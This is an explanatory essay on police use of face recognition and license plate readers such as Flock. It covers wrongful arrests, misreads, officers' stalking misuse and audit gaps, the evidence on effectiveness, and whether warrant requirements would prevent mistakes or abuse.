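By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases because there is no national record of how many face searches American police run. The count would also leave out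 people who accept a plea deal without learning that software picked them out.

Plate readers have produced more documented mistakes. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) found at least 27 wrongful stops or arrests since 2018, and by autumn its list had grown to 36 entries. In nearly two-thirds of the original 27, officers pointed guns at people before realising the mistake. One of the stops, in Sherwood, Arkansas, involved a couple with their six-week-old baby in the back seat.

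Flock says that its cameras read 93 of every 100 plates correctly. At 20 billion reads a month, that means about 1.4 billion misreads a month. Most do no harm, because the misread number does not belong to a wanted car. But wanted cars are rare, so the few misreads that do match one can outnumber the genuine matches. In Roseville, California, police received 1,427 alerts over two years for cars that were supposedly stolen or used in a felony, and the cameras had misread the plate in 71 percent of them.

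Camera errors caused only about a third of the 27 cases. In the rest, officers typed in the wrong plate, left a recovered car on the stolen-car list or misunderstood what the system showed. Police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered Brittany Gilliam and her family out of an SUV at gunpoint and handcuffed them because of an alert for a motorcycle with Montana plates. The *Brief of Amici Curiae the Innocence Project and the Center on Race* (2026), which supports the two residents suing Norfolk, attributes such mistakes partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence. It cites a study in which readers of mammograms found 68 percent of cancers unaided, but only 52 percent when a computer aid had failed to mark them. The study took place in a clinic rather than at a roadside, but an officer who expects an armed car thief has even less time to question an alert.

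Searches by a car's appearance have led to longer detentions. After an attempted carjacking, San Diego police used Flock to look for a red Alfa Romeo, found one and arrested all three people in it. It was the wrong car, and had been five miles away at the time of the crime. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail. In Detroit, officers investigating a drive-by shooting looked up Dodge Chargers recorded in the area and impounded Isoke Robinson's for three weeks. A camera had recorded her car two miles from the shooting, and its fog lights were intact, while the gunman's car had none.

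### Officers who track people they know

The Washington Post reviewed police and court records and found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing license plate readers (reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, August 2026). In 26 cases, officers allegedly tracked wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. A police chief in Georgia looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. In Wisconsin, an officer allegedly checked whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic and recorded his searches as "welfare" checks.

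Flock replied that such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Fifty would be about 0.04 percent, but that counts only officers who were caught. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), the Institute for Justice's list of plate reader abuse and error, grew from just over 140 incidents in mid-August to 279 by early December. Many of the newer cases came to light when journalists noticed odd patterns in search logs or when departments audited their own logs.

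An audit can find misuse, but departments often do not run one until someone complains. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* lists about 90 cases and reports that, of those it analysed, internal investigations first uncovered only a few, while most emerged after victims went to the police. Some officers allegedly made so many improper searches that even a crude check would have caught them. Prosecutors in Indiana accuse one deputy of more than 6,000 illegal searches, and an officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly made more than 10,000.

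### What the search logs show

Logs are much less useful for detecting improper searches that don't target the same person repeatedly. Norfolk's logs contained 230,000 searches over two years, and officers explained nearly a third of them with "cj", "stolen" or "inv". One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and no one noticed. Wheeler, a former crime analyst who was an expert witness for the Norfolk residents, says officers there sometimes gave reasons that looked illegal, such as "protest". In Alexandria, also in Virginia, records showed at least 56 apparent violations of department policy, most of them searches without a case number or an adequate explanation.

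The Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law point out that the Electronic Frontier Foundation examined searches by 3,900 agencies from December 2024 to October 2025 and found hundreds connected with political demonstrations. Some of those searches may have concerned real crimes at a demonstration, but a one-word reason is not enough to tell. The Texas search of 83,000 cameras is easier to judge. According to the Institute for Justice, a deputy ran it at the request of a woman's abusive partner, to find her after she had allegedly had a medication abortion.

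The federal government has also used this kind of data to monitor the driving habits of millions of people, and used the results to justify traffic stops on other pretexts, according to an Associated Press investigation cited in the Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk’s License Plate Reader* (2026).

### Arrests, solved cases and crime rates

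London's police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them over violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). By then the technology had led to a total of over 1,400 arrests, and police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the people arrested. Without the cameras, officers probably would not have come across most of those people on the same day. But many were already wanted, so police might have found some of them later by knocking on doors.

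The force also tested fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. It made 173 arrests and said that crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than in the same months a year earlier, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. That comparison cannot show that the cameras caused the fall, because crime may have fallen just as much in similar places without them.

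Most figures for plate readers come from Flock. Its claim to have helped with a million investigations in a year could include cases in which a witness had already named the suspect. Records from Piedmont, California, show that 99.7 percent of its plate reader hits from 2013 to 2019 produced no investigative lead. The Innocence Project's brief describes these as Flock hits, but Flock only installed its first camera in 2017. In Oak Park, Illinois, a civilian oversight board concluded in 2025 that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that Flock's cameras had played a meaningful role in any investigation there. Typically, a third or more of the stops that followed an alert ended with police releasing the driver because the data was wrong.

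Neither town is typical of a big city with many stolen cars. Wheeler, who wants a warrant rule, still thinks the cameras are worth buying. He calls the evidence that they reduce crime "pretty meh" but notes that each costs less than $3,000 a year. If helping to solve a case is worth $500, a figure he deliberately set low, a camera that helps with six cases a year pays for itself. He admits that the calculation is rough, because he has found no persuasive estimate of what solving another case is worth. The calculation also doesn't show how many cases a typical camera helps to solve.

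Much less is known about large video networks. *Eagle Eyes* (McInerney, 2026) reports that Chicago has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a system of more than 40,000 cameras. It finds that nobody has adequately studied how well such networks work, particularly in the largest American cities.

### Whether a warrant would stop mistaken arrests

A warrant for the search would not have protected Woodruff. Police were investigating a real carjacking and had a picture to search with, so a judge would very likely have approved the search, and the software would still have returned the wrong woman. Police needed to compare her with the footage before arresting her. States such as Maryland and Montana forbid police from treating a facial recognition match alone as probable cause.

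A warrant requirement would have helped the couple in Arkansas even less. The camera misread their plate and sent an alert as they drove past, and nobody searched records of their past movements. Even Wheeler, who wants warrants for historical searches, would let police use such alerts without one. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026) uses the case to introduce an argument for warrants, but the argument is about stored records of where people have been, which are a good reason to require warrants.

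Officers could avoid many of these stops by reading the plate themselves before they turn on their lights, as Virginia law in effect requires. In 2014 a federal appeals court let a San Francisco driver, Denise Green, sue officers who had held her at gunpoint after a camera misread a 3 as a 7. None of them had checked her plate first, although police policy required it. Agencies also need to remove recovered cars from their lists promptly. Keeping plate data for less time would not prevent these stops, because the mistake happens within seconds of the photograph.

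The San Diego and Detroit cases are exceptions. A warrant that limited the query to cameras near the crime, around the time it happened, would probably have excluded a car two or five miles away. Police could also have set those limits without a judge, but to apply for a warrant they would have had to decide in advance how close a car had to be to count as evidence.

### Whether a warrant would stop misuse

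An officer who stalks a former partner is already breaking the rules and usually lying about the reason for the search, so a law that merely requires a warrant would only give him another rule to break. Wheeler concedes that his own proposal would not prevent this kind of abuse, but the Institute for Justice still considers a warrant requirement essential. Both can be right, because much depends on the software. The Georgia chief could have ticked a box marked "warrant" 600 times, but he would have had to deceive a judge repeatedly if the software ran a query only after a court had issued an authorisation code.

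A supervisor's approval would not have stopped him either, since he was the most senior officer in his department. That is a strong reason to involve someone outside the police, though not necessarily a judge. Wheeler suggests having a state agency do the audits and automatically flagging any plate that an officer searches twice within two days. In April 2026 Flock introduced a feature that looks for such patterns, but police departments can leave it off.

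Outside audits depend on detailed logs. According to the activist site Have I Been Flocked, Flock told customers in December 2025 that it was removing officers' names, plates and typed reasons from audit logs. Without those details, outsiders would struggle to spot an officer who repeatedly searches for the same person. Even a complete log can name the wrong officer if someone uses a colleague's login, as an Indianapolis officer allegedly did to track his former wife more than 1,000 times. Accountability also depends on penalties for misuse. Idaho's attorney general did not prosecute a sheriff who had searched for his own wife's car hundreds of times, partly because misusing a plate reader was not a separate crime there.

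Short limits on data retention help less than their supporters suggest. Wheeler observes that officers who stalk people search for them repeatedly, so a 21-day limit does not hinder them. Even if data were deleted within minutes, these officers could set an alert for a partner's car.

A warrant requirement would do most to prevent searches with vague or political purposes. A stated reason such as "La la la la" cannot establish probable cause, and neither can attending a protest. A judge would also have to ask why federal agents wanted to watch millions of drivers they did not suspect of anything. In abortion cases, the outcome would depend on the law the judge had to apply. If the deputy in Texas had described a suspected offence, a judge might well have approved a search, though probably not one of 83,000 cameras. Illinois bars sharing plate data to enforce another state's abortion restrictions.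 A purpose limit like this protects women more directly than a warrant requirement because it does not depend on what another state decides to punish.

### What a warrant would cost

If every search in Norfolk's logs had needed its own warrant, judges would have received about 315 applications a day. Reading them would have taken nearly 16 hours a day at the three minutes Utah's judges typically spend on each application. A rule covering every query would probably either cut the number of searches drastically or turn judges' approval into a formality. In practice the burden would be much smaller, since one warrant could cover many queries in the same investigation and a check on a stolen car might not need one.

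Wheeler thinks requiring warrants for historical searches would not seriously impede investigations. He would let police search the last few hours of records without a warrant, which would cover a gas station robbery that someone has just reported. Police would need a warrant for anything older, but they could keep the records for longer. Murder investigations often take more than 30 days to identify a suspect, by which time many departments have deleted their license plate data. Under his scheme, detectives would lose some time on routine cases but could solve some old ones, and defendants could use the same records to show that they were somewhere else. But a longer record is also more valuable to a thief or a future government.

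The cases most at risk from a warrant rule are those where police have only a vague suspicion and need the footage to develop it. Wheeler's view that few investigations would suffer comes from his experience as an analyst, and neither Flock's totals nor the London arrest figures show how many useful searches began without probable cause. A police department could find out fairly cheaply by having officers record what they know before each query, then checking months later which queries helped solve a case. If a state adopted a warrant rule, researchers could also compare the change in the number of crimes its police solved with the change in similar towns across the border.
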